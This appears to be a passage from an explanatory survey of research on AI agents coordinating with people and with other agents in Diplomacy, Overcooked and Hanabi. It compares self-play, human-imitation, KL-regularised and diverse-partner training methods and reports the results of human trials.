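For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues needed opponents that played somewhat like people. One was DipNet, which Paquette and colleagues had built in 2019 by *behavioural cloning*, training a model to predict, and so imitate, the moves in human games. The stronger one was SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues described in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020). SearchBot combines its own imitation model with search.

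Gray and colleagues trained the imitation model on 46,148 online games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. On each turn, SearchBot uses this model to find the most likely orders for every player, then uses regret matching to approximate an equilibrium among those orders. It assumes that everyone will play like the imitation model from the next turn on. SearchBot uses no self-play training, so its predictions of the other players' later moves come entirely from human games.

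SearchBot played 116 anonymous games with people on webdiplomacy.net. Its average score was 26.6% ± 3.2%, against 14.3% for an average player, and it ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players.

Gray and colleagues also checked whether separate runs of the search settle on conflicting equilibria. They averaged the strategies from two independent runs and found that the result was about as close to an equilibrium as either strategy alone. The check covered only one turn at a time, and both runs started from the same model imitating human play. The result suggests that players can compute equilibria separately and still choose compatible strategies if they share a good model of the rest of the game.

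### One agent among six of another kind

The standard test puts one agent in one seat and copies of another agent in the other six, so parity is again 14.3%. The table includes DNVI-NPU, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained with a method similar to DORA's, but starting from human play.

| One agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six DNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
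| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| DNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA playing against six SearchBots scored 11.0% ± 1.5%, somewhat below parity (14.3%). One SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1% ± 0.4% and was nearly always eliminated or left with very little. If the agents differed only in skill, the better one should have scored above 14.3% when it was alone, but neither did.

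Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA again with a different random seed. A single copy of one agent scored 7.5% ± 1.0% against six copies of the other, and 3.2% ± 0.7% when the roles were reversed. Like the Hanabi agents from separate runs, each agent did much worse with copies of the other than with copies of itself.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the agents had reached different equilibria, for example by adopting different conventions for which of two allied units attacks and which supports.

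### Other explanations for these scores

DORA might have scored higher with more training. Seven-player games last four to five times as long as two-player ones, and computing each equilibrium takes about three times as many operations. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used a smaller network and left out the search for better orders early in training. An agent trained from scratch for 300,000 updates without this search scored 3.5% against SearchBots. It scored 8.0% after 60,000 more updates with the search, and DORA scored 11.0% after 600,000 updates.

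The two DORA runs scored 7.5% and 3.2%, each among copies of the other. These scores suggest that each run relied on its opponents playing as its own copies did. Too little training does not explain them. If one run had learned less, the other should have scored above 14.3% against copies of it, and if both had learned equally little, both should have scored about 14.3%.

The test may also favour the six copies. They make the same calculations, so they predict one another well and can match their support orders, while the outsider cannot. Gray and colleagues provided evidence of this when they invited the first- and second-placed players from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in SearchBot. The two experts played 35 games, each alone against six SearchBots, and averaged 5.7%, compared with 22.5% against six copies of the imitation without search. SearchBot was good,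 but it ranked 17th on a website, so it is unlikely to have been that much stronger than two of the world's best players. An outsider's low score among six DORAs is therefore weak evidence that DORA plays in an especially unusual way.

The advantage of six copies isn't overwhelming, since DNVI-NPU scored 36.3% among SearchBots. This explanation also partly overlaps with the one about conventions, because the copies gain from sharing expectations that the outsider lacks. The advantage mainly affects how large the problem looks. In their later paper, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained DORA and filled each seat at random from a varied population of agents, most of them based on human play. DORA then scored 13% ± 1%, close to parity.

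None of these tests shows that DORA had reached an equilibrium of the seven-player game. It was easy to exploit even in the two-player game, where theory supports its method. A more cautious reading is that each run learned habits that worked well only among its own copies, whether or not they formed an equilibrium. There were also only two runs, so the scores are weak evidence of how often separate runs would agree.

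### Why starting from human play is not enough

One solution is to start self-play from an imitation of human play instead of from random moves. Bakhtin and colleagues did this with DNVI, an agent named after *deep Nash value iteration*, the training method it shares with DORA. Both of its networks were first trained on human games. In a variant called DNVI-NPU, for "no proposal update", a fixed imitation of human play proposed all the moves during training games. A second proposal network learned from the results, but the program used it only after training.

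| Agent | Training updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| DNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |
| DORA | 600,000 | 22.8% | 11.0% |

Both agents did better than DORA, so the human start helped. DNVI-NPU did much better than DNVI, but both did worse against opponents that resembled people after more training with copies of themselves. The standard errors are between 2 and 3 points, so DNVI's small decline among SearchBots could be chance, but DNVI-NPU's fall from 36.3% to 28.4% probably isn't.

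In the driving game, starting self-play from human behaviour would be enough. If people keep left 90% of the time, keeping left scores higher from the first update, and self-play strengthens the habit. But human play in Diplomacy is not an equilibrium, and training can lead away from it. Suppose people often leave a border with an ally unguarded. The agent learns to take the empty province, its copies learn to guard the border, and soon the copies no longer rely on cooperation as people do. Each step improves the agent's score against its current copies, but nothing in training moves its play back towards that of the people it will eventually face.

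The learned proposals improved the agent's play. When Bakhtin and colleagues used the human imitation model to propose moves after training as well as during it, DNVI-NPU's score against SearchBots fell from 36.3% to 25.7%. The agent had found better moves than the imitation model proposed, but it drifted away from human play when those moves shaped its training games.

### A penalty for departing from human play

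Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a method called piKL that keeps pulling the agent back. It uses an *anchor policy*, a fixed imitation of human play, and subtracts a penalty for departing from it. Player *i* tries to maximise

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where uᵢ is the average payoff, πᵢ is the player's strategy, τᵢ is the anchor and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

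D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)].

It is zero if the two are identical and becomes large if the player often makes moves that people rarely make. If Q(a) is the average payoff of move *a* against the other players' strategies, the best strategy under the penalty chooses *a* with probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people make the usual move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. The usual move averages a payoff of 0.30 and the unusual one 0.35. Without a penalty, the agent would always choose the unusual move. The divergence of that strategy from the anchor is log(1/0.1) = 2.30. With λ = 0.1, always making the unusual move is worth 0.35 − 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.12, while copying people exactly is worth 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.305. The best compromise is to make the unusual move 15% of the time. With λ = 0.01, this rises to 94%. A strong penalty therefore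 stops the agent from abandoning a human habit for a small gain but lets it avoid a serious mistake.

The penalty can also remove an equilibrium. Suppose two copies in the driving game have learned to keep right, but the anchor keeps left 90% of the time. With λ = 0.2, the best reply to a partner who always keeps right is to keep left 6% of the time. The best reply to that strategy keeps left 10% of the time, and the next replies keep left 14%, 19%, 30%, 54% and 93% of the time. The copies end up keeping left almost always. With λ = 0.1, they would still keep right, so the starting point still matters if the penalty is weak. In this game, the keep-right equilibrium disappears when λ rises above about 0.18.

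Jacob and colleagues found that penalizing a program for departing from a model that imitates human play can make it both stronger and more humanlike. Imitation models often play worse than the people they copy, perhaps because they don't plan ahead. In chess, adding a search tied to the imitation model raised the share of moves predicted correctly, for players rated about 1900, from 53.2% to 54.3%. With some settings in chess and Go, the search won more than 90% of games against the imitation model alone while still predicting human moves better. In no-press Diplomacy, their piKL algorithm predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better. A related search gave similar results in Hanabi.

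### Modelling several kinds of player

In piKL, a single value of λ describes how closely other players follow human habits and also limits the agent's own choice of move. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues separated these two roles in *distributional lambda piKL*, or DiL-piKL. When the method computes an equilibrium, each player draws λ at random from a fixed list. The lower the value, the more the player favors a high score over human habits. The agent then chooses its own move with a low λ, so it makes nearly the best reply to this mixed group.

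During play, the list is usually 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, each with equal probability, and the agent itself uses 0.0001. In the example above, a player would make the unusual move 15% of the time with the highest value, 94% with the next and almost always with the other two. Averaged over the four values, the agent would expect the unusual move about 77% of the time. On the first turn, the agent uses higher values so that its openings are more varied and more like people's.

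Bakhtin and colleagues used this method to train Diplodocus. The training loop is much like DORA's, but it starts from networks trained on about 46,000 human games, replaces regret matching with DiL-piKL and leaves out DORA's special search for better orders. The anchor stays fixed throughout training. They trained Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

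They also trained BRBot, an approximate best response to the imitation of human play. Such an agent may not be the best partner for people, because the imitation makes mistakes that people would avoid, and an agent trained against it can learn to depend on those mistakes. The low-λ players in DiL-piKL make fewer of them, so training also prepares Diplodocus for opponents who play well.

In the mixed population of agents, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, compared with 20% for DNVI-NPU, 18% for BRBot, 15% for DNVI and 13% for DORA. The standard errors were about 1 point. All these agents had the same network design, so the comparison supports penalizing departures from human play over only starting training from human play. But five of the eight background agents in the population also used DiL-piKL, which may have favored Diplodocus.

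The penalty had to be applied during training to help much. When Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL during play alone, with networks trained only to imitate human games, it gave little or no improvement over an ordinary equilibrium search. During training, DORA and DNVI became worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High became much stronger and still predicted them well.

### A tournament with people

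Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and all players were anonymous. The people knew that one opponent was an agent but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour rather than by results to discourage collusion. DORA, BRBot and the two versions of Diplodocus each played 50 games.

The table uses Elo ratings to rank the 39 people and four agents who played at least five games. The ratings account for the strength of the opponents and the country each player was given.

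| Player | Rank of 43 | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |
| Lowest-ranked person | 43 | 1% ± 1% | 7 |

DORA, which was trained from scratch, did about as well as the average person in a mixed group. Its 13% is well within one standard error of 14.3%, and the six people in its games averaged 14.5% each. In the ranking, 28 people finished above it and 11 below.

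The standard errors are large because Diplomacy scores vary greatly from game to game. Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA is 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 4-point lead over BRBot is smaller than its standard error of nearly 6 points. The tournament also does not show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. One person averaged 35% over only two games, and another scored 29% in a single game.

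The games also did not end as planned. Each was supposed to have a 20% chance of ending at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance per year after that, to keep games to a few hours. But the contractor running the tournament ended too many of the first 80 or so games between 1909 and 1911. The agents had trained for the intended end dates, so the error may have affected their results, but it is hard to say which agents it helped. It seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between DORA and Diplodocus.

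DNVI and DNVI-NPU did not play in the tournament, so its results cannot separate the benefit of the penalty from the benefit of starting with human play. Only games between agents provide evidence for that distinction.

### What expert players saw

Three expert players reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played them. Each expert received seven games by each agent, one for each country. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like one and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another called it "very weak" and preferred Diplodocus-High.

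The experts agreed that DORA was weak, saying that it picked fights with too many neighbours, failed to support possible allies and misjudged what people would do. One observed that it seemed to expect opponents always to make the best move and not to act out of revenge. An agent that had played only against copies of itself could be expected to have these faults. But the experts also criticised its openings and its defence, and one saw easily avoidable blunders even when it was working alone. Some of DORA's weakness was therefore probably just poor play, which fits the signs that it needed more training. The two causes are hard to separate by watching the games, because a gap in its defence might also be there because its copies never attacked that spot.

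BRBot made different mistakes. One expert thought it tried too hard to cooperate, signalling friendship to every neighbour at once, which made the signals meaningless. Another said it issued supports that invited other players to take its own supply centres. This fits the concern about training against an imitation of human players, which may respond to such orders differently from people.

Diplodocus could stay compatible with people without copying them. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls a game in which he was Austria and Diplodocus was Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres early, which players of the no-press game would often take as an act of war, yet it finished in an extremely strong position. This is only one game, and Zijlstra isn't an entirely independent witness, since he is a co-author of the paper on Cicero, another agent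 from Meta AI. Diplodocus can make such moves because it models other players as following human habits more closely than it does.

### Cicero, DipLLM and newer agents

Meta AI's Cicero (2022) plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. An agent trained from scratch could hardly learn to do this, because nothing would lead its copies to use English with each other. Cicero learned from many human games and used CoShar-piKL, a search method related to piKL.

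*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) instead adapted a general language model to the no-press game. The agent reads a text description of the board and chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking account of the orders it has already chosen, so it doesn't have to compare whole sets of orders. To produce training data, Xu and colleagues had DipNet play games and used piKL, anchored to DipNet, to work out how good each set of orders was. DipLLM therefore learned about human play indirectly, through DipNet's imitation of it.

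In games among several kinds of agent, DipLLM scored an average of 23.0% ± 0.1%, compared with 20.8% ± 0.3% for Cicero, 6.6% for DNVI and 5.7% for DORA. None of the agents used an equilibrium search during these games, although Cicero, DNVI and DORA were all designed to work with one. DipLLM also won more than 14.3% of games when it played alone against six copies of Cicero that did use a search. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, but they inferred Cicero's figure from the number of processors used. The results show that a language model can learn strong play from relatively few games, but all of DipLLM's opponents were programs, so we can't tell from these results how well it would do with people.

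More recent work relies more on language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game. After each round of negotiation, the software prompts the model to record its agreements, whether it intends to keep them, and whether each other player is an enemy or an ally. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) compares an agent called COS-PLAY with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the paper's example, COS-PLAY repeatedly used one fleet to support another and grew from four supply centres to six, while GPT-5.4 attacked on three fronts and stayed at five for 13 phases. A single example cannot show which agent is better, and coordinating its own fleets does not test whether an agent can coordinate with a stranger.

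## Trials with human partners in Overcooked and Hanabi

An agent that misjudges people in Diplomacy can still benefit from an opponent's mistakes. In Overcooked, an agent and a person share one score, so the person's mistakes lower the agent's score too. Carroll and colleagues used this contrast to explain why programs trained by self-play do so well against experts at games like Go and StarCraft, even though people play differently from any opponent the programs faced in training. Mixed teams of people and programs had also done well at Dota and Capture the Flag, but that may be due more to the programs' individual skill than to good coordination.

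### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues needed an agent that had learned something about people, so they recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After dropping incomplete and very poor games, they had 12 to 17 games for each of their five kitchens. They split the games in half and trained an imitation model on each half. One model became a training partner, and the other served as a *human proxy*, a stand-in for people in tests.

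They then compared three main kinds of agent. The first trained by ordinary self-play, the second trained in a small population whose members played with each other, and the third, a human-aware agent, learned a best response to the imitation model. The human-aware agent usually began with self-play and gradually moved to training with the model, because agents that trained with a competent model from the start often never learned to cook well and let the model earn the points.

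In simulated games, the self-play and population agents scored far lower with the human proxy than with agents like themselves. They struggled even to match an agent that simply imitated human play. Some of the drop was unavoidable because the proxy was less skilled than they were. To see how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy and used its score as a benchmark. The human-aware agent came closer to this benchmark, but the self-play agents fell well short of it, so the proxy's lack of skill does not fully explain their low scores.

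A program that planned instead of learning had the same trouble. It computed a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after its partner moved. It scored well with a copy of itself but much worse with the proxy, largely because its plans assumed the partner would move as efficiently as possible. Planning with an exact model of the proxy improved the score. Planning with the other imitation model could score much lower than either of these methods, because the two cooks got stuck in loops. A model of human play can therefore lower the score if the agent relies on it too heavily.

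### Sixty people in five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues next recruited 60 people and paired each of them with one kind of agent for all five kitchens. The human-aware agent outscored both of the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its advantage across all five was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01).

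The results of the agent trained with the imitation model varied by kitchen layout. It did better with people than people had done with each other in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages. In the other starting position, it had learned to leave most of the work to its partner. It gained less in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the imitation model predicted human play poorly.

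The comparison with self-play depends partly on which games are counted. Participants knew their partner was an AI, and some mainly watched it or got in its way, apparently to see where it would break. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 such games from the main analysis. With those games included, the human-aware agent still clearly beat the population agent, but its advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The exclusions were spread fairly evenly across the three kinds of agent (15, 11 and 15), so they do not obviously favour one of them.

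The failures in these trials show what the self-play agents had learned. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, they used only the top pot. When a person began filling the bottom pot, they stood waiting for a soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually expected traffic to flow in one direction on each part of the route, and they kept colliding with anyone coming the other way until that person gave up. The human-aware agent kept to its own route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

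In Cramped Room, an agent with a finished soup always stepped right and then down to deliver it, even when someone was blocking the way and stepping down first would have avoided them. People soon noticed and kept out of that corner. Such adjustments probably explain why the differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy, which could not adjust. A team's score therefore partly measures how well the person copes with the agent.

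Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human-aware agent succeeded simply because its training partner, which was more erratic than a self-play agent, exposed it to a wider variety of situations. They thought this unlikely, because the population agent, which was supposed to be more robust, had similar problems. They conceded that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance without human data.

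### Varied partners instead of human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) pursued this possibility in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seeds. From each, they kept three *checkpoints*, or saved versions: the untrained network, the version that had reached half the agent's final score, and the finished agent. They then froze all 96 versions, so that only a new agent could adapt, and trained that agent to play well with them all.

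Strouse and colleagues intended the seeds to supply different conventions and the checkpoints to supply different levels of skill. They tested the contribution of each by removing the checkpoints and varying the size and memory of the partners' networks. The table gives the average number of soups each version delivered per game with partners it had not trained with.

| Partner | Full method | Finished partners only | Full method with varied networks | Finished partners with varied networks |
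|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier checkpoints more than halved the score with the human proxy. This suggests that mismatched conventions may not be the main problem, since training with 32 finished agents should have solved much of it, unless their habits were too much alike. An agent also has to cope with a partner who is slow, idle or wrong. Strouse and colleagues found that people in their trial moved rarely, and an agent trained only with expert copies gets no practice with such partners.

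The trial recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each played 20 one-minute games with varying agents and kitchens, and after every second game said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with self-play, population-trained or human-aware agents (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and did at least as well in every kitchen. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each alternative.

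Its behaviour differed as one would expect from Carroll and colleagues' account. It got stuck less often, and in kitchens with two pots it used both almost equally, as people did, while all the other agents strongly favoured one.

The trial shows that an agent can learn to work with people in these kitchens without data from human play. It is weaker evidence that training with varied partners is better than training with human data, because the human-aware agent had little data to learn from. Strouse and colleagues collected only five games between people per kitchen, compared with at least 12 in the earlier study, and reserved half of that data for the human proxy. They suggest that combining varied partners with imitations of people might work better than using either alone.

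### Whether the partners are varied in the right way

The method uses a half-trained agent as a substitute for a person of middling skill. *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents* (Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024) compared the two in Overcooked and found that they behave very differently. Self-play agents learn the task in a different order from people. A beginner usually understands from the instructions that soup has to reach the counter, but may be slow or clumsy in delivering it. A half-trained network may carry out one part of the task perfectly without having learned that the soup must be delivered.

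The result of the trial with 114 people stands despite this objection, since a partner can be useful in training without resembling any person. But the objection does make the result harder to extend to other games. Learning to work around a useless partner may be enough in Overcooked. In a game like Hanabi, though, a beginner's mistakes carry information about what the beginner believes, unlike an untrained network's moves.

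People may also have preferences that were not represented among the training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and starts making tomato soup in a kitchen that has both ingredients. The Fictitious Co-Play agent, whose partners had all learned to make onion soup, adds onions anyway, which produces a worthless mixture. Adding partners from more random seeds would not help if every self-play run is trained on the same score and ends with the same recipe.

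Other methods deliberately create differences between training partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one of these, CoMeDi, with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Of the four agents, only CoMeDi scored higher with them than an expert human partner did, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.045).

### Self-play in many kitchens

All these methods keep the kitchen fixed and change the partner. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) changed the kitchen instead. Their agent trained only with copies of itself, while a program kept generating new kitchens with the pots, onions and serving counters in different places. The agent worked better with unfamiliar partners, including people, than self-play in a single kitchen would suggest.

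The difference is easy to state in symbols. Let J(π, p; m) be the average score of an agent π with a partner p in kitchen m. The methods maximise

- ordinary self-play: J(π, π; m) in one kitchen;
- Fictitious Co-Play: the average of J(π, p; m) over many partners p, in one kitchen;
- cross-environment self-play: the average of J(π, π; m) over many kitchens m.

A habit such as "always use the top pot" works in one kitchen and fails in the next, so an agent that trains in many kitchens has to learn something more general. Carroll and colleagues predicted in 2019 that training on arbitrary kitchens might make self-play more viable for this reason. The result qualifies the claim that self-play itself is at fault, because much of the trouble in Overcooked seems to come from agents training with copies of themselves in a single kitchen.

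Some conventions work in every environment, though. Zhang, Liang and colleagues showed this with a simple foraging task in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). The grid has two goals, and two agents score only if both go to the same goal and stay there. Agents trained with fixed goals, by either self-play or Fictitious Co-Play, failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by cross-environment self-play handled new positions well with familiar partners but did much worse with partners from other training runs. A rule such as "go to the higher goal" would have this effect, since it applies to nearly any grid but is no better than "go to the lower goal", which another run might learn.

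Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of variety. They trained several self-play agents across generated environments and kept early, middle and late checkpoints of each. They then trained a new agent with this collection across many environments, maximising the average of J(π, p; m) over both p and m. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends on what the partner does. This task encourages the agent to learn how its partner behaves, and cross-play scores fell when they removed it. When both the partners and the goal positions were new, the combined method scored about twice as high as cross-environment self-play. These foraging results all come from pairs of agents.

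In their human trial, Zhang and colleagues assigned 73 people to one of two Overcooked kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. Their method scored significantly higher than the five others, which included Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and cross-environment self-play. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. It had never trained in either kitchen, while the methods that train in a single kitchen had trained in the one where they were tested.

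More variety among the training partners does not explain this success. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently partners act in the same situation, and in both kitchens their collection was the least varied of the four they compared, while CoMeDi's was the most varied. Practice in many kitchens, the prediction task, or the kind of variety may therefore matter more than the amount of variety.

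The trial also bears on the objection about checkpoints. After training, the researchers could estimate from the agent's internal activity whether its partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint. When they applied the same test to games with people, the players it classed as late checkpoints reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was weak. Checkpoints may therefore share some signs of skill with people even if they make different mistakes.

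### Partners that have to avoid something

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found a way to vary the partners without building new environments. They choose a situation from earlier training games, such as standing at a certain point with an onion, and penalise the training partner for coming close to it. If s̃ is the blocked situation and s′ the one the partner reaches, its reward becomes

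r − α / (distance from s′ to s̃ + ε),

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner must find another way to do the job, perhaps by walking around the other side of the counter. Some situations are indispensable, such as picking up a plate, and blocking them would only produce a useless partner. The program therefore estimates how much each block costs and gradually stops using the most damaging ones. The main agent is free of penalties, and its partner in each round of training is either its own copy or a blocked partner, with equal probability.

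Kang and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds. The table shows how agents scored when paired with copies of themselves and with agents from other runs of the same method.

| Kitchen | Self-play, with copies | Self-play, other runs | Fictitious Co-Play, other runs | State blocking, with copies | State blocking, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 246 | 168 |
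| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 333 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 257 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 193 | 160 |

How well self-play agents from different training runs work together depends heavily on the kitchen. They almost completely failed in Forced Coordination but lost only about a quarter of their score in Cramped Room. In Asymmetric Advantages, they scored 499 with each other and 500 with copies of themselves. But in that same kitchen, Carroll and colleagues had seen self-play agents wait at the top pot while people filled the bottom one. This suggests that separate runs can share a habit that people do not have, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different versions of the program.

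The remaining 78-point gap in Counter Circuit shows that state blocking doesn't remove every private habit. State blocking came closer in a task where four agents had to reach four different goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs, while the scores with state blocking were 982 and 957. There are 24 ways to assign four agents to four goals, and each self-play run had settled on its own assignment.

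Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, one with every kind of agent (there were seven) in every one of the five kitchens. They did not know which kind they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per soup delivered and the highest ratings for smooth teamwork.

Kang and colleagues' method also beat cross-environment self-play, but they list only five training environments for their version of cross-environment self-play, which makes this a weak test of a method designed to use a great many. They also tuned the penalty separately for each kitchen. Neither 2026 trial included the other's new method, so the trials do not establish which is better. Both support the view that an agent can learn to cooperate with people in Overcooked by training only with artificial partners, if that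 training forces it to cope with more than one way of working.

### Scores and preferences in Hanabi

Coordination in Overcooked is mostly visible because both cooks can see the whole kitchen, and a person who meets an agent in a corridor can step aside. In Hanabi, a player who misreads a hint may not find out until they play the card, so trust in a partner matters more.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared two agents as partners for people. One had learned through Other-Play, the method that relabels colours to discourage private codes. The other, SmartBot, follows programmer-written rules that, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), include common human conventions. Average scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot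 and generally viewed the learned agent negatively.

A modest difference in score is hard to detect in a game as variable as Hanabi, so the finding does not establish that SmartBot was the better player, or even that the two were equally good. It does show that people can dislike a partner with whom they score respectably. Strouse and colleagues saw the same thing in Overcooked, where people preferred the human-aware agent to the population-trained one although teams with either agent delivered similar numbers of soups. An agent that achieves its score by making its partner do all the adapting may be tiring to work with, and outside an experiment people can stop using it.

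Rule-based agents also had room to improve their scores with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best of these agents averaged 15 points with people, compared with 17 for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live.

### An agent that stays close to human play

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games from the website BoardGameArena, far more human data than anyone has collected for Overcooked. As a baseline, they followed Carroll and colleagues by training a model to imitate people and then training an agent as a best response to that model. The agent averaged 23.19 points with the imitation model, which averaged only 19.72 with itself. Hu and colleagues suspected that the agent had partly learned to exploit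 flaws in the model, the same concern as with BRBot in Diplomacy.

Their own agent, piKL3, uses the penalty for departing from human play, described above for Diplomacy, in three places:

1. **Better models of people.** The imitation model plays worse than strong players do. The researchers had it search ahead under penalties of different strengths, recorded 250,000 of the resulting games, and trained a new model on them. It could imitate several levels of skill and averaged about 22 to 23 points with itself.
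2. **A best response with human habits.** The agent trains with this new model. When two moves are almost equally good, a small penalty makes it choose the one that people would be more likely to make.
3. **Search during play.** People sometimes create situations that the agent never met in training, where its network may suggest something disastrous. The agent therefore simulates the consequences of its moves, but departs from the network's choice only if another move looks much better.

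Hu and colleagues first tested how well the agents worked with strangers. They recruited 56 people, from newcomers to experts, through forums, social media and Hanabi groups. Each person played one game with piKL3, one with the baseline and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random, the players were anonymous and could not chat, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal them as agents. Under the strict scoring used here, a team that lost all three lives scored zero.

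| People tested | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Both agents scored higher than the experts on average, but the evidence for a real difference is limited. piKL3's lead of 2.64 points over the experts is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the scores are treated as independent. An analysis that compared each person's three games might be more precise. The two agents' scores were too close to show which agent was better.

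In the table, experts averaged 23.14 points with other experts and 9.12 with beginners. The same beginners averaged over 14 points with either agent, so their mistakes alone do not explain the experts' low score with them. Hu and colleagues explain that the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which its members recognise easily. Much like a self-play agent, experts had therefore become very good at a way of playing that strangers did not share. The agents had learned from a more mixed group and did worse than experts only with expert partners.

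The trial included no agent trained without human data. Hu and colleagues left such agents out because they scored much lower when paired with programs that imitate people, about 16 points against 23, which would have made the comparison unfair. The trial therefore can't show whether methods like those that succeeded in Overcooked would also work with people in Hanabi, where an agent has to guess what its partner's hints mean.

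### What changes when partners keep playing

Nearly all these trials measured a first meeting, or something close to it. In the Overcooked trials with 40, 73 and 114 people, partners changed constantly and each game lasted about a minute. In Hanabi, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes an experiment in which 94 people played two games with each of three partners, one human and two artificial. The paper acknowledges that this captures little of a long partnership. A short trial is the right test of zero-shot coordination, but most people work with an assistant or a colleague more than once.

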